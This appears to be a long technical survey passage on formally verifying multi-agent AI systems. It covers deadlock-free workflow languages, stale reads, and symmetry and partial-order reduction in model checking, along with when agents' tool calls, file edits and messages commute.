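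Bollig and colleagues proved that any partial run of the derived programs can continue to a proper end, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem covers every workflow in the language, so no one has to search the joint states. The total size of the derived programs grows at most in proportion to the number of agents times the length of the workflow. For a workflow of fixed length, going from seven agents to twenty raises this bound about threefold. The same increase in agents would multiply the number of joint states in the TraceFix lock tasks by about 500 billion.

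In return, the language restricts what agents can do. Each agent must receive its messages in an order fixed by the workflow, so the language cannot express a lock that goes to whichever agent requests it first. The theorem also covers only runs that end. It assumes every loop eventually stops, and it does not guarantee that a call to a language model ever returns.

This approach lets AI agents write new workflows while they run, which is one of its attractions. Dantas and colleagues describe such changes as a general obstacle to verifying in advance, which requires a fixed, finite workflow. In the system by Bollig and colleagues, a program checks each new workflow before the agents execute it, and the guarantee against deadlock then applies.

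A workflow without deadlocks can still give the wrong answer. In a small experiment, six language models had to write workflows that divided a calculation among three calculator agents. If the calculation involved division by zero, the final result was supposed to be 0. Three models never produced a workflow that passed the checks. GPT-4.1 passed the checks on its first attempt in all ten runs, but four of its workflows gave the wrong result. These four replaced only the division by zero with 0 and returned −10 for the whole calculation.

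### When an agent acts on old information

An AI agent may spend seconds or minutes generating text between reading shared data and acting on it. In Khan's example, an agent reads a travel date of 14 June and starts preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, but the agent still books the flight for 14 June. The faulty lock is similar, because an agent checks in one step and acts in another, but the gap here is much longer. A verification model that treats reading, generating and writing as one indivisible step cannot represent this fault.

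Khan defines this and three related faults in TLA+: an agent may plan to use a tool that has since disappeared, build on another agent's work that has since been withdrawn, or have its actions take effect in the wrong order. TLC found an example of each with two agents, at most two shared pieces of data and at most four operations. Such small models are enough to show that a fault can happen. To show that detection and prevention methods work, Khan used Verus, a tool for checking proofs about Rust programs.

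Locking data the whole time an agent generates text prevents outdated reads, but in Khan's experiments it raised the use of language models by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another method lets agents work without locks and rejects an agent's changes if the data it relied on has since changed. This raised use by about 8% on one kind of task and did not clearly raise it on the others.

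Khan assumes that the language model's output follows entirely from what the agent has read, whereas TraceFix treats it as a free choice. Khan's assumption fits systems that record each output and reuse it when they replay a run. Khan acknowledges that in other systems the definitions can classify what happened in a particular run, but not what else the agent might have done. Free choice is the safer assumption for a proof that has to hold whatever the language model outputs.

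### Ready-made properties

An engineer who has a model still needs properties to check. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 properties for a common arrangement in which a host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents or tools. Sixteen of the properties concern the host, and the other 14 concern how a sub-task moves between 11 states, such as "created", "awaiting dependency", "in progress" and "failed". One safety property requires that a sub-task start only after the ones it depends on have finished. One liveness property requires that every sub-task eventually complete, end in an error or be cancelled.

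The work supplies models and properties but no verified system. Whether the properties hold depends on each system's rules. For instance, if failure is always possible and the rules do not limit retries, a sub-task could fail and restart forever, which would violate the liveness property.

### Several agents in one automaton

Models that represent each AI agent separately are still rare. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found only two that verified multi-agent systems. Both model the whole system as a single automaton, a machine that is in one state at a time. One combines several factory robots this way and checks that their assigned tasks cause no collisions and happen in the right order. The other, *AgentVerify*, used only one agent in its experiments.

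A single automaton can represent several agents, since a model checker also builds one large machine when it combines local states into joint states. But the automaton has to preserve each agent's separate steps. If it follows only one sequence of steps, it has no interleavings, so faults like the one in the split lock cannot appear in it. TraceFix, which is not among the 38 studies, does give each agent its own process. An engineer judging a claim to have verified a multi-agent system should therefore ask whether the model contains several agents that can act in different orders.

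## Symmetry reduction: treating interchangeable agents as one kind

A model that gives each agent its own steps contains many joint states that differ only in which agent is doing what. In the drawing of the lock example, agent 1 is waiting and agent 2 is idle in joint state B, and the two are swapped in C. Both agents follow the same rules, so whatever can happen from B can also happen from C with the names exchanged. Symmetry reduction treats such joint states as one. For the lock with ten agents, this reduces 6,144 joint states to 21.

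### Permutations, orbits and the quotient model

A permutation of the agents reassigns their names. If agents 1, 2 and 3 are working, idle and waiting, swapping the names of agents 1 and 3 gives a joint state in which agents 1, 2 and 3 are waiting, idle and working. A permutation is a symmetry of the model if it maps every transition to a transition of the model and every initial joint state to an initial joint state. In the lock example, every permutation is a symmetry because no rule refers to a particular agent and all agents start idle.

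The orbit of a joint state consists of all the joint states that the symmetries can turn it into. The quotient model keeps one joint state from each orbit, its representative. One representative leads to another if, in the original model, it has a transition to any member of the other's orbit. Donaldson and Miller (2009), in *On the constructive orbit problem*, use a two-agent lock as their example. Its eight joint states form five orbits:

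```
              {A}: both idle, free
                       |
         {B, C}: one waiting, one idle, free
              /                    \
 {D, F}: one working,        {E}: both waiting,
    one idle, held                free
              \                    /
        {G, H}: one working, one waiting, held

Releasing the lock leads back up:  {D, F} to {A},  {G, H} to {B, C}
```

With n agents, only the number of waiting agents matters while the lock is free, and it ranges from 0 to n. While the lock is held, one agent is working and 0 to n − 1 others are waiting. The quotient therefore has (n + 1) + n = 2n + 1 joint states. For 100 agents, that is 201 states, compared with 6.5 × 10³¹ in the original model.

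### Which properties carry over

If permuting the agents leaves both the model and the property unchanged, the property holds in the quotient exactly when it holds in the original model. Mutual exclusion is such a property, because renaming the agents doesn't change whether two of them are working.

Donaldson and Miller also give "agent 2 never works" as a property that fails the condition. If the tool keeps D and G as representatives, agent 1 is the one working in both, so agent 2 never works in the quotient and the tool would wrongly report that the property holds. If it kept F and H instead, it would find the violation, so the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of representatives.

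Liveness properties need more care because the quotient does not record which agent is which. "Every waiting agent eventually works" treats all agents alike, but it follows one agent over time. The quotient's loop from {B, C} through {E} and {G, H} back to {B, C} is the same whether one agent starves or the two take turns. A common solution is to single out agent 1 and treat only the others as interchangeable. Checking agent 1 is enough because a symmetry of the full model can exchange it with any other agent. For the lock, this gives 5n − 2 joint states, or 48 for ten agents.

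### How much symmetry can save

When all n agents are interchangeable, a verifier can record how many agents are in each local state instead of recording each agent's state. This is called counter abstraction. Some proofs for any number of agents use a coarser version that counts up to a limit and records anything above it as "many".

Each way of distributing n agents among k local states corresponds to a row of n dots with k − 1 dividers placed among them. The dots before the first divider are the agents in the first local state, and so on. There are C(n + k − 1, k − 1) such arrangements, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Ten agents with three local states give C(12, 2) = 66. The lock can be free or held, which doubles this to an upper bound of 132, but only 21 of these are reachable under the rules. For a fixed k, the count grows only polynomially with the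 number of agents.

The saving is also limited to a factor of n!, because n agents have n! permutations and so no orbit contains more than n! joint states. An orbit reaches that size only if every agent is in a different local state. For ten agents, 10! is about 3.6 million, but the largest orbit in the lock example has 1,260 joint states and the average is about 293.

This ceiling matters when each agent has many local states. The five agents in *AgentVerify* have 120 local states each. If they are interchangeable, symmetry reduction cuts their 25 billion joint states to 225 million, close to the best possible reduction by a factor of 5! = 120. But ten agents with 1,000 local states each have about 3 × 10²³ joint states even after the reduction. Symmetry reduction works best on large groups of simple agents and does little for a few complicated ones.

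Other parts of a system, such as tasks, can be interchangeable too. The earlier example in which 20 agents each claim a different one of 20 tasks was hard for decision diagrams, and it has more than 2 × 10¹⁸ joint states. If the agents are interchangeable, only the set of claimed tasks matters, which leaves about a million states. If the tasks are interchangeable as well, only the number of claimed tasks matters, which leaves 21.

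### Finding the representative

The checker takes a representative, computes the possible next joint states from the ordinary rules, and replaces each with its representative before looking it up in the list. It therefore never has to build the original model.

When all agents are interchangeable, the checker can find a state's representative just by sorting the agents' local states. If numbers stand for local states, (3, 2, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 2, 1) both sort to (1, 2, 3, 3), so the checker treats them as the same state.

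When only some permutations are symmetries, sorting all the agents in one list can merge joint states that differ. Suppose three coordinators have three workers each. We can exchange two workers of the same coordinator, or two coordinators together with their teams, but not two workers from different teams. Sorting all nine workers together would therefore be wrong. The correct method is to sort the workers within each team and then sort the teams, keeping each with its coordinator. Donaldson and Miller give algorithms that recognise such structures automatically.

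For arbitrary symmetries, it is hard to decide whether two joint states belong to the same orbit. *Symmetry reductions in model checking* (Clarke, Jha and colleagues, 1998) showed that this orbit problem is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. The paper also showed that the orbit problem is easy for many kinds of symmetry that are common in practice. Many tools represent each orbit by the member that comes first in sorted order, and finding this member is NP-hard in general.

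A tool can try every permutation if there are few of them, as in a ring of 100 agents, which has 100 rotations. Otherwise it can use a method that may find more than one representative for the same orbit. Donaldson and Miller propose repeatedly applying a few basic exchanges until none of them moves the joint state earlier in sorted order. Any extra representatives the checker stores waste some memory but do not affect the verdict.

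Symmetry reduction is also harder when local states contain agents' names. If agent 1 is waiting for a reply from agent 3, a permutation that swaps agents 3 and 5 must also change agent 1's local state to "waiting for agent 5". Plain sorting no longer works, because moving one agent can change the local states of others. Models of AI agents that address messages to one another often have local states of this kind.

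The engineer also needs to know which permutations are symmetries before the search starts. Some modelling languages guarantee that every permutation of the agents is a symmetry by letting rules compare agents' names only for equality, so no rule can apply only to agent 1. Other tools draw a graph of which agents communicate with which and compute the graph's symmetries. Declaring the agents interchangeable without checking is risky because, if they are not, the checker may skip joint states that no representative covers, which would invalidate the proof.

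### Properties about what agents know

Some properties concern knowledge, for example that no agent ever finds out another agent's secret. In these models, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable joint state that looks the same to that agent as the current one. Removing joint states can therefore give the modeled agent knowledge that the real agent does not have.

*A symmetry reduction technique for model checking temporal-epistemic logic* (Cohen, Dam and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a puzzle. Some of n children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead but its own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows if it is muddy. If k children are muddy, those children work it out in round k. The property to verify is that a child says it knows exactly when it does know.

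In the muddy children puzzle, each of n children may be muddy or clean, so there are 2ⁿ starting joint states. Because the children are interchangeable, we can reduce these to n + 1 representatives, one for each number of muddy children, but the reduced model can be wrong about what a child knows. Suppose the representative with one muddy child is the one where child 2 is muddy, and consider the joint state where nobody is muddy, before the father has spoken. Child 1 sees only clean foreheads and can't see its own, so it can't rule out being the one muddy child. But the reduced model has no state where only child 1 is muddy, so child 1 appears to know that it is clean.

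Cohen and colleagues fix this by changing how the checker evaluates knowledge. For each stored joint state, the checker also covers the permuted versions. Exchanging children 1 and 2 in the stored joint state where child 2 is muddy gives the missing one, where child 1 is muddy. To child 1, this looks the same as the joint state where nobody is muddy. Instead of storing the missing joint state, the checker exchanges the names in the statement and checks "child 2 is muddy" in the stored one. Since that is true, child 1 does not know that it is clean. Cohen and colleagues proved that the reduced model then gives the same verdict as the original. When several permutations have the same effect on the agents named in the statement, the checker needs to try only one of them, so it doesn't have to try all n! permutations.

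Their other example is the dining cryptographers, who sit at a round table and want to find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without revealing who. Each compares a coin toss with a neighbour's, so only rotations of the table are symmetries. The reduced model assumes that either agent 1 paid or none of them did. The table shows some of the running times.

| Example | Agents | Without reduction | With reduction |
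|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy children | 10 | 50 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Muddy children | 15 | 2,602 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Muddy children | 16 | 2,082 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Dining cryptographers | 13 | 35 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Dining cryptographers | 14 | 302 seconds | 9 seconds |

The savings for the muddy children grow quickly with the size of the group. The cryptographers' times are more erratic. With 14 cryptographers, the reduction cuts the number of joint states by a factor of only 7.5, from 737,280 to 98,304, yet the check runs about 34 times faster. Cohen and colleagues used a symbolic checker, and adding one agent can sharply increase or decrease the size of its decision diagrams. For the muddy children, the reduction saved much less memory than time because the permutations required extra diagrams.

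### What breaks symmetry

An agent's position in a network can rule out most permutations as symmetries. In a ring of 100 agents where each talks only to its neighbours, rotations reduce the number of joint states by a factor of at most 100. If all the agents were interchangeable, the reduction could in principle be a factor of 100 factorial.

Fixed identities can remove even rotational symmetry. In the dining philosophers problem, neighbours in a ring share locks, and the protocols of Xia and colleagues have every agent take its locks in alphabetical order. One agent then reaches first for the lock on the opposite side from everyone else, so rotating the ring no longer gives the same model.

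Identical agents often need such a rule to coordinate at all. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed AI agents in a ring and had each pick one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. If they all start with the same colour and follow the same fixed rule, they all switch at once, over and over. Agents using OpenAI's o3 model escaped this loop when some decided to wait a turn. In a smaller test, agents using GPT-5.1 proposed that the one with the smallest ID should switch while the others stay. A formal model in which any agent may wait is still symmetric, but one that contains the ID rule is not, because swapping two agents' IDs changes which one has to switch.

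Priorities usually break only part of the symmetry. Sistla and Godefroid, in *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry In Model Checking* (2004), describe three users who share a resource, with user a always served first. Users b and c are interchangeable, but a is not. When all three request the resource, the model has a single transition, which gives it to a. The method of Sistla and Godefroid has three steps:

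1. Add the transitions that would exist without priorities, here those that give the resource to b or c. All three users are now interchangeable.
2. Build the quotient of this larger model. Label each transition with the condition under which it exists in the real system, and with a permutation that keeps track of which agent is which.
3. While checking the property, follow only the transitions whose condition holds.

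Sistla and Godefroid compared this with ordinary symmetry reduction, which may exchange only agents of equal priority. On a system with 80 clients, four of which had their own priority levels, their method took 51 seconds and 6.6 megabytes of memory, while ordinary reduction took 97 seconds and 21 megabytes. With only one special client, their method was slightly slower, at 14 seconds compared with 12. In a test on the FireWire protocol, which connects devices by cable, it stored about a third as many representatives when building the quotient, but the final stage of the check, where the priorities still add work, explored 80,530 combined states under either method.

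### Are AI agents interchangeable?

Copies of one language model share their weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. They usually differ in their prompts, memories and roles. Whether these differences break the symmetry depends on what the verification model contains.

If the model lets each agent choose freely among its permitted actions, agents are interchangeable when they may use the same tools, take the same locks and send the same messages to the same kinds of agent. Their prompts, memories and underlying language models can differ. For example, a cautious reviewer and a careless one are interchangeable because the model allows both verdicts for both of them. If the four researchers in the survey-paper task of Xia and colleagues followed identical programs, symmetry could at best have cut the 7.7 million joint states by a factor of 4! = 24, to about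 320,000.

Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, also define agent types independently of how the agents happen to behave. Two agents have the same type if some relabelling maps one to the other and preserves the expected rewards for every way the agents could act. Two agents can share a goal without being interchangeable, for example when both receive a reward that depends only on what agent 1 does. This definition of type is too weak for model checking, because a quotient model needs the transitions to match. Wang and Lawry construct a game in which exchanging the agents changes some transition probabilities but leaves all expected rewards the same.

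Prompts and memories do matter once the model describes how agents behave, for example by giving each reviewer a probability of approving a change. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) compared group conversations among copies of one language model with conversations among different models. The prompts contained only a nickname and a list of the other participants. The agents' behaviour profiles, which included how often each took the lead or agreed, had a similarity score of 0.85 among copies and 0.56 in mixed groups, where 1 means identical. Some of the difference between copies may be chance, since the language models drew their words at random.

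Designers often make copies differ on purpose. The agents in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) all ran on one language model, but each had its own personality, beliefs and expertise. Experience can add to such differences. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six AI agents over several months and measured how easily a program could tell the agents apart by the content of their writing. They were almost indistinguishable in early April and clearly distinct by mid-May, although they stayed alike in conversation with one another. Because these agents ran on several different language models, the result is only indirect evidence about copies of a single model.

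Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, tested the causes more directly by running 50 agents on one language model and giving some of them another agent's prompt or accumulated memory. Either change moved an agent's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. Much of what distinguishes these agents is therefore text, which an engineer could in principle include in the local state. All 50 would then follow one agent template and be interchangeable again. But even if each agent's text were only a 20-letter note, there would be about 10¹⁴¹⁵ joint states, and symmetry could reduce that number by a factor of at most 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

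Symmetry can also fail when the model of an agent's behaviour is sensitive to the order of its input. With an ordinary language model, exchanging two colleagues may change an agent's decision because their messages appear in a different order. *Set-LLM* (2025) proposes an architecture that removes this sensitivity for items that have no natural order. Learned controllers for robots can have a similar flaw. In *MAWAM* (2026), a single model controls several robots, and reordering the robots in its input reorders its output only approximately, because part of the encoding depends on position. Training on shuffled orders encourages symmetry, but the theorem about quotient models requires exact symmetry.

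### The price of differences

The table below shows how the number of joint states depends on the number of agent types. The figures are for 100 agents with ten local states each, and a checker that handles a million joint states per second. Agents of the same type are interchangeable, so the total is the product of the counts for each type.

| How the 100 agents differ | Joint states | Search time |
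|---|---|---|
| All alike | 4.3 × 10¹² | 7 weeks |
| One special agent, 99 alike | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 15 months |
| Two types of 50 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 5 million years |
| Five types of 20 | 1.0 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10²¹ years |
| All different | 10¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10⁸⁶ years |

A system with one coordinator and 99 identical workers has only about nine times as many states to search as one with 100 identical agents, whereas an even split into two types produces too many to search. These figures are upper bounds, and a system's rules may make most of the joint states unreachable, as the lock's rules do.

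An engineer can sometimes avoid the split by letting every agent in the model take any action allowed to any type. Every run of the real system is also a run of this more permissive model, so if mutual exclusion holds in the model, it holds in the real system. For the five types of 20 agents each, this would bring the count back to 4.3 × 10¹². The checker may raise false alarms, for example when a tester in the model deploys software that only the release agent may deploy. The model also cannot rule out deadlocks, because an added action may let an agent continue where the real agent would be stuck.

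## Partial-order reduction: skipping orderings that make no difference

Unlike symmetry reduction, partial-order reduction works even when every agent is different, as long as the agents often act independently. If two agents' steps don't affect each other, their order makes no difference to the result, so the model checker can explore just one order.

### Independent steps

Two steps by different agents are independent if, whenever both are possible, neither makes the other impossible and both orders lead to the same joint state. In the drawing of the lock example, the two agents' steps from idle to waiting are independent. From joint state A, where both agents are idle, the system reaches E through B if agent 1 starts waiting first and through C if agent 2 does.

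Partial-order reduction helps most when the agents never interact. If each of n agents takes three steps, each has four possible states, so there are 4ⁿ joint states. A checker that lets agent 1 finish, then agent 2, and so on visits only 3n + 1 of them. For ten agents, that is 31 joint states instead of 1,048,576. The agents can reach the other states too, but every run ends in the same joint state, so a checker looking for deadlocks can skip those states without missing any deadlocks.

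A shared lock makes some steps dependent. If two agents are waiting and the lock is free, either can take it, but then the other can't, so the checker has to try both cases. Releasing the lock makes taking it possible, and many tools treat any two steps that use the same lock as dependent, even though taking and releasing technically meet the definition of independence because they are never possible at the same moment. Starting to wait is still independent of everything the other agents do, because it changes only the agent's own local state.

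To check mutual exclusion in the lock example, the checker can follow only the step in which the lowest-numbered idle agent starts waiting. If no agent is idle, it follows every possible step. With two agents, it visits A, B, E, G, H and C, and skips D and F. With n agents, it visits 3n joint states. For ten agents, that is 30 states, compared with 6,144 without reduction and 21 with symmetry reduction.

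### Choosing which steps to follow

The steps that the checker follows from a joint state form an ample set. Choosing a small one is safe for most properties under four conditions:

1. If any step is possible, the set contains at least one. Otherwise the search would stop early and miss everything beyond that point.
2. No step that depends on a step in the set can happen before some step in the set does. Suppose agent 1 is waiting for a message but may give up at any time, while agent 2 is still writing the message. Giving up and writing are independent, so it may seem safe to follow only the step in which agent 1 gives up. But then the checker would never explore what happens when the message arrives.
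3. Unless the set contains every possible step, its steps do not change any fact that the property mentions. Suppose one agent approves a change and another deploys it, and nothing makes the second wait for the first. The two steps are independent, but if the checker follows only the approval, it will miss the run in which deployment comes first.
4. Every loop in the reduced model includes a joint state where the checker follows all possible steps. Otherwise, if agent 1 keeps checking an empty inbox, the checker could follow that loop back to its starting point and never explore agent 2's step, which might delete a file.

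The first two conditions are enough to preserve every deadlock. The second is the hardest to check because it concerns what the agents might do later. *Partial order reductions for model checking temporal-epistemic logics over interleaved multi-agent systems*, by Lomuscio, Penczek and Qu (2010), gives an algorithm that compares a step only with the other steps possible at that moment. In the example with the late message, it could therefore explore only the step where agent 1 gives up. An engineer who reuses this algorithm should first check that no agent can choose between a private step and a shared step that another agent is not ready for.

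Tools also use persistent sets and stubborn sets, which are similar to ample sets. A persistent set is a set of steps that other agents cannot interfere with, whatever they do outside it. A stubborn set may also contain steps that are not possible yet. Because its definition compares whole sequences of steps and doesn't need a fixed list of independent pairs, the checker can sometimes follow fewer steps.

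### Why properties may not mention the next step

Suppose agent 1 approves a change while agent 2 writes an unrelated note. Either order produces a run of three joint states, but the change is approved by the second state if the approval comes first, and only in the third if the note comes first. The property "the change is approved in the next joint state", checked at the start, is therefore true only of the run where the approval comes first, so a checker that keeps only one of the two runs could give the wrong verdict.

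Both runs satisfy "the change is eventually approved". They are stuttering equivalent, meaning that they show the same facts in the same order and differ only in how many steps each fact lasts. Partial-order reduction preserves properties that hold either for both of two such runs or for neither. This excludes properties that use "next" or anything built from it, such as "within three steps". Losing these properties usually matters little, because the number of steps between two events in an interleaving model depends on how often unrelated agents move.

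### Finding conflicts before or during the search

A static method identifies independent steps by examining the agents' programs before the search starts. To be sound, it has to treat two steps as dependent whenever it can't rule out a conflict. For example, if two agents each edit a file that they choose while running, it has to treat the edits as dependent because both agents might choose the same file.

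Dynamic partial-order reduction, introduced in 2005, finds conflicts between agents by running them. The checker runs all the agents to the end in some order and records what each step read and changed. If two steps by different agents conflicted and could have happened in the opposite order, the checker goes back to the point before the first of them and tries that order. If the agents edited different files, it doesn't need to go back to reorder their edits, but it must still try runs in which they choose other files.

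The number of orders can remain large even after reduction. If ten agents each take the same lock once, they can do so in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million, and no two are equivalent. In its usual form, the dynamic method doesn't store the joint states it has visited, so it has to run all of these orders. Laurent, Jéron and Quinson (2025), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid*, note that dynamic methods can be inefficient at finding bugs that occur only in some runs of a real-size application. They propose exploring runs out of sequence so that the search doesn't get stuck in a large, uninteresting part of the model.

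Using real AI agents for these 3.6 million runs would cost roughly $690,000, based on the price of about $0.19 that Xia and colleagues paid for each run of a group. The checker would also have to record the language model's outputs so that it could replay each run exactly up to the point where it changes the order. After that point, an agent may read something different, in which case its recorded output no longer applies. The dynamic method is more practical on a verification model in which the agents choose freely.

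### Experiments on what agents know

Properties about knowledge need an extra condition. If a property mentions what agent 1 knows, the ample set can include a step that changes agent 1's local state only if the checker follows every possible step. Otherwise, reordering such steps relative to the facts in the property could change what agent 1 knows.

Lomuscio and colleagues tested this on three systems. In the first, trains share a tunnel, and a train in the tunnel should know that no other train is there. The second is the dining cryptographers again. The third consists of caches, which hold local copies of shared data. A cache with a changed copy should know that the other copies are invalid.

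| System | Agents | All joint states | After reduction | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 10 trains | over 2,048 | 39 | over 50 |
| Cryptographers | 3 | 864 | 448 | 1.9 |
| Cryptographers | 8 | 15,116,544 | 900,864 | 17 |
| Caches | 2 | 322 | 82 | 3.9 |
| Caches | 6 | 4,451,778 | 1,311,698 | 3.4 |

The trains are close to the ideal case, since a train outside the tunnel doesn't affect the others. With n trains, the reduced model has 3 + 4(n − 1) joint states, while the full model grows exponentially. For eight cryptographers, the running time fell from 79 minutes to under four. The caches benefit much less, and the reduction factor doesn't grow with their number. Each additional cache makes both the full and reduced models about ten times larger, so the reduction is too small to allow for even one more cache.

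These figures are for linear-time properties, which describe each run separately. Branching-time properties also describe which alternatives remain open during a run, so the reduced model has to preserve more of the original. For the most general branching-time logic in the paper, the cryptographers model shrank by less than 1%. A version for a more limited branching-time logic reduced the eight-cryptographer model to 1.3 million joint states, but did not reduce the trains model. All three properties also have linear-time versions, and an engineer who can choose should use those.

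### Experiments on what agents can force

*Towards Partial Order Reductions for Strategic Ability*, by Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues (2020), extends the method to questions about what a coalition can force when agents move separately and each sees only its own local state. It changes the ample-set conditions only by counting every step by a coalition member as changing a fact in the property. The reduction therefore never reorders the coalition's own steps. It may reorder independent steps by other agents, but coalition members cannot notice this, so their strategies prescribe the same actions as before. The result does not cover properties that use "next" or that place one strategy inside another, as in "agent 1 can ensure that agent 2 is able to stop the transfer".

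The argument fails when agents see the whole joint state. An agent could then decide to act only if another agent has not acted yet. This strategy allows the run in which the agent acts first but rules out the run in which it acts second, even though the two steps are independent.

The savings again varied with how much the agents interact. Jamroga and colleagues found that the reduced model grew only linearly with the number of trains. In a pipeline where each process passes its output to the next, the reduction removed over 90% of the joint states in the larger examples. They also modelled an election with a coercer, and asked whether a voter can vote for one candidate while giving the coercer a receipt for another. With seven voters, the reduction removed 62% of the joint states, a factor of about 2.6. If the number of joint states more than doubles with each added agent, a reduction of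 this size allows about one more agent at best. However, the known practical algorithms for this kind of question take time exponential in the size of the model, so even a modest reduction can save a lot of time.

Later work has made the method more widely usable. Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk (2020) found that the underlying definition of a strategy's outcomes ignored runs that end, so some losing strategies counted as winning. They repaired the definition and proved that the reduction still works. *STV+Reductions* (2023) implements it in a tool for checking strategic ability, and Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) extended the reduction to agents that remember the past.

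### Agents that move at the same time

If ten agents each take three steps and all move at every tick of a clock, the system passes through only four joint states, and there are no interleavings to skip. Models of this kind become large when there are many joint actions. The checker can't drop a joint action just because its parts commute, since each joint action may lead to a different joint state.

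Steps are also less often independent in such systems, because an agent's next local state can depend on what the others choose at the same tick. *Towards partial order reduction for model checking temporal epistemic logic*, an earlier paper by Lomuscio, Penczek and Qu, does define two runs of agents that act together as equivalent if each agent goes through the same local states in both and all dependent steps keep their relative timing. This definition helps only if agents can stand still while others move, and the paper gives no algorithm for finding a smaller model.

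### When two tool calls commute

When a verification model lets the language model choose freely, an agent can take the same actions whatever it has read, so generating text is independent of everything the other agents do. Conflicts can arise only over things the engineer has modelled, such as locks, channels and files, and a checker can find these conflicts from the verification model's rules. But those rules rest on assumptions about the real tools, for example that a call changes one file and nothing else.

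*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each tool call by its footprint, meaning everything it reads or writes. Two calls conflict if one of them writes something in the other's footprint. Agents can therefore conflict even when they write to different places. In a test on a live computer cluster, one agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of a program while another was preparing a test copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second looked up the version before the repair. Both reported success, but the new copy ran the faulty version. This could not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started.

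Two calls with overlapping footprints can still commute. For example, two calls that each add 1 to a counter both write to it, but their order doesn't matter. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) notes that whether calls commute depends on the pair and often on the current state. For instance, two payments of $40 commute if the account holds $100, but if it holds $60, whichever comes first prevents the other.

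AI agents also tend to read far more than they need, such as an entire code repository, so almost any write by another agent falls within their footprint. Lyu and colleagues therefore use the language model to judge whether a change matters to the agent's plan. One inexpensive model got this wrong in 5% of trials. That error rate may be acceptable while agents are working, but a sound reduction cannot rely on such judgments, because a wrongly skipped ordering may be the only one that contains a violation.

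The reduction comes from steps by different agents, since a model keeps each agent's own steps in sequence anyway. Dependencies within one agent therefore matter less here, even though they are frequent. *SPORK* (2026) reports that only 15–25% of tool calls in two common benchmarks could run in parallel with the call before them.

### Who can certify independence

The person who builds a tool is usually best placed to state its footprint. Lyu and colleagues explain that software can't work out the footprint from the call alone, because a call may affect things that don't appear in its arguments. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also relies on declared footprints, and its software keeps a write ahead of any later call that uses the same resource.

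Common standards don't yet provide this information. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, lets a tool's provider indicate whether the tool only reads, may destroy data, can safely repeat a call, or interacts with the outside world. None of these hints indicates whether two different calls commute. Two calls that only read commute, so the read-only hint could be useful, but under the protocol clients must not trust any hint unless it comes from a trusted server.

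Other systems infer independence, with weaker guarantees:

- *Agentao* (2026) runs calls to the same tool instance one at a time and may run independent tools in parallel. This protects the tool's internal data but doesn't establish that two different tools use different files.
- *ParaAgent* (2026) asks a language model to judge from the tools' descriptions whether one call must come before another.
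- *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) infers from recorded runs which actions need no fixed order. A conflict that never appeared in those runs could go unnoticed.
- Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, reconstructs what agents have read from their web requests. In one experiment, the requests in a single step revealed only 26.1% of what the agents used.

The safest assumption in verification is that an unknown call conflicts with everything. This makes the reduction smaller but keeps it sound. *TomasuLLM* (2026), a system that speeds up agents by running calls out of order, similarly does not run a call early if it can't trace the call's effects.

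Some systems detect conflicts while agents run, much as dynamic partial-order reduction does. Like the lock-free method described earlier, *Atomix* (2026) and *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) reject work based on outdated reads. These checks cover only the order that occurred, whereas a model checker would also go back and explore the others.

### File edits

Git, the usual tool for combining programmers' changes, directly tests whether two edits are compatible. It reports a merge conflict when adding one change prevents it from adding the other automatically. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging over 107,000 changes proposed by AI agents and found conflicts in 27.67% of them.

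Checking whether two agents changed the same file is a poor substitute for trying the merge. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) examines 167 pairs of conflicting changes. In 79 of them, the agents had changed no files in common. The likely reason is that the agents started from different versions of the code, and a merge also includes the differences between those versions. The researchers could reapply both changes to the same starting version for 48 of these 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. A verification model of such agents therefore needs to record which version each one started from.

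A trial merge usually took about 0.02 seconds, so Subramanian and colleagues recommend testing every pair when possible. But a clean merge shows only that the changes don't conflict as text. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file, the changes merge cleanly in either order and the merged program is broken.

### Messages and shared logs

Messages to different agents commute, but two messages to the same agent generally don't if the agent handles them in order of arrival. Some pairs of steps can be swapped in one direction only, which *On the Complexity of Checking Soundness of Natural Reductions* (2026) calls semi-commutativity. For example, if an agent reads the oldest message in its inbox and another agent then sends it a new one, the two steps can be swapped. But if the send comes first and the inbox was empty before it, they can't be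 swapped, because the agent would have nothing to read.

Messages to the same agent can still be independent if they concern separate matters. *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2026) gives the example of computers in a ring electing a leader by passing votes along. Steps for different votes use separate data, so their order doesn't matter, but steps for the same vote must stay in sequence. Similarly, a coordinator that keeps a separate record for each task could handle reports on different tasks in any order.

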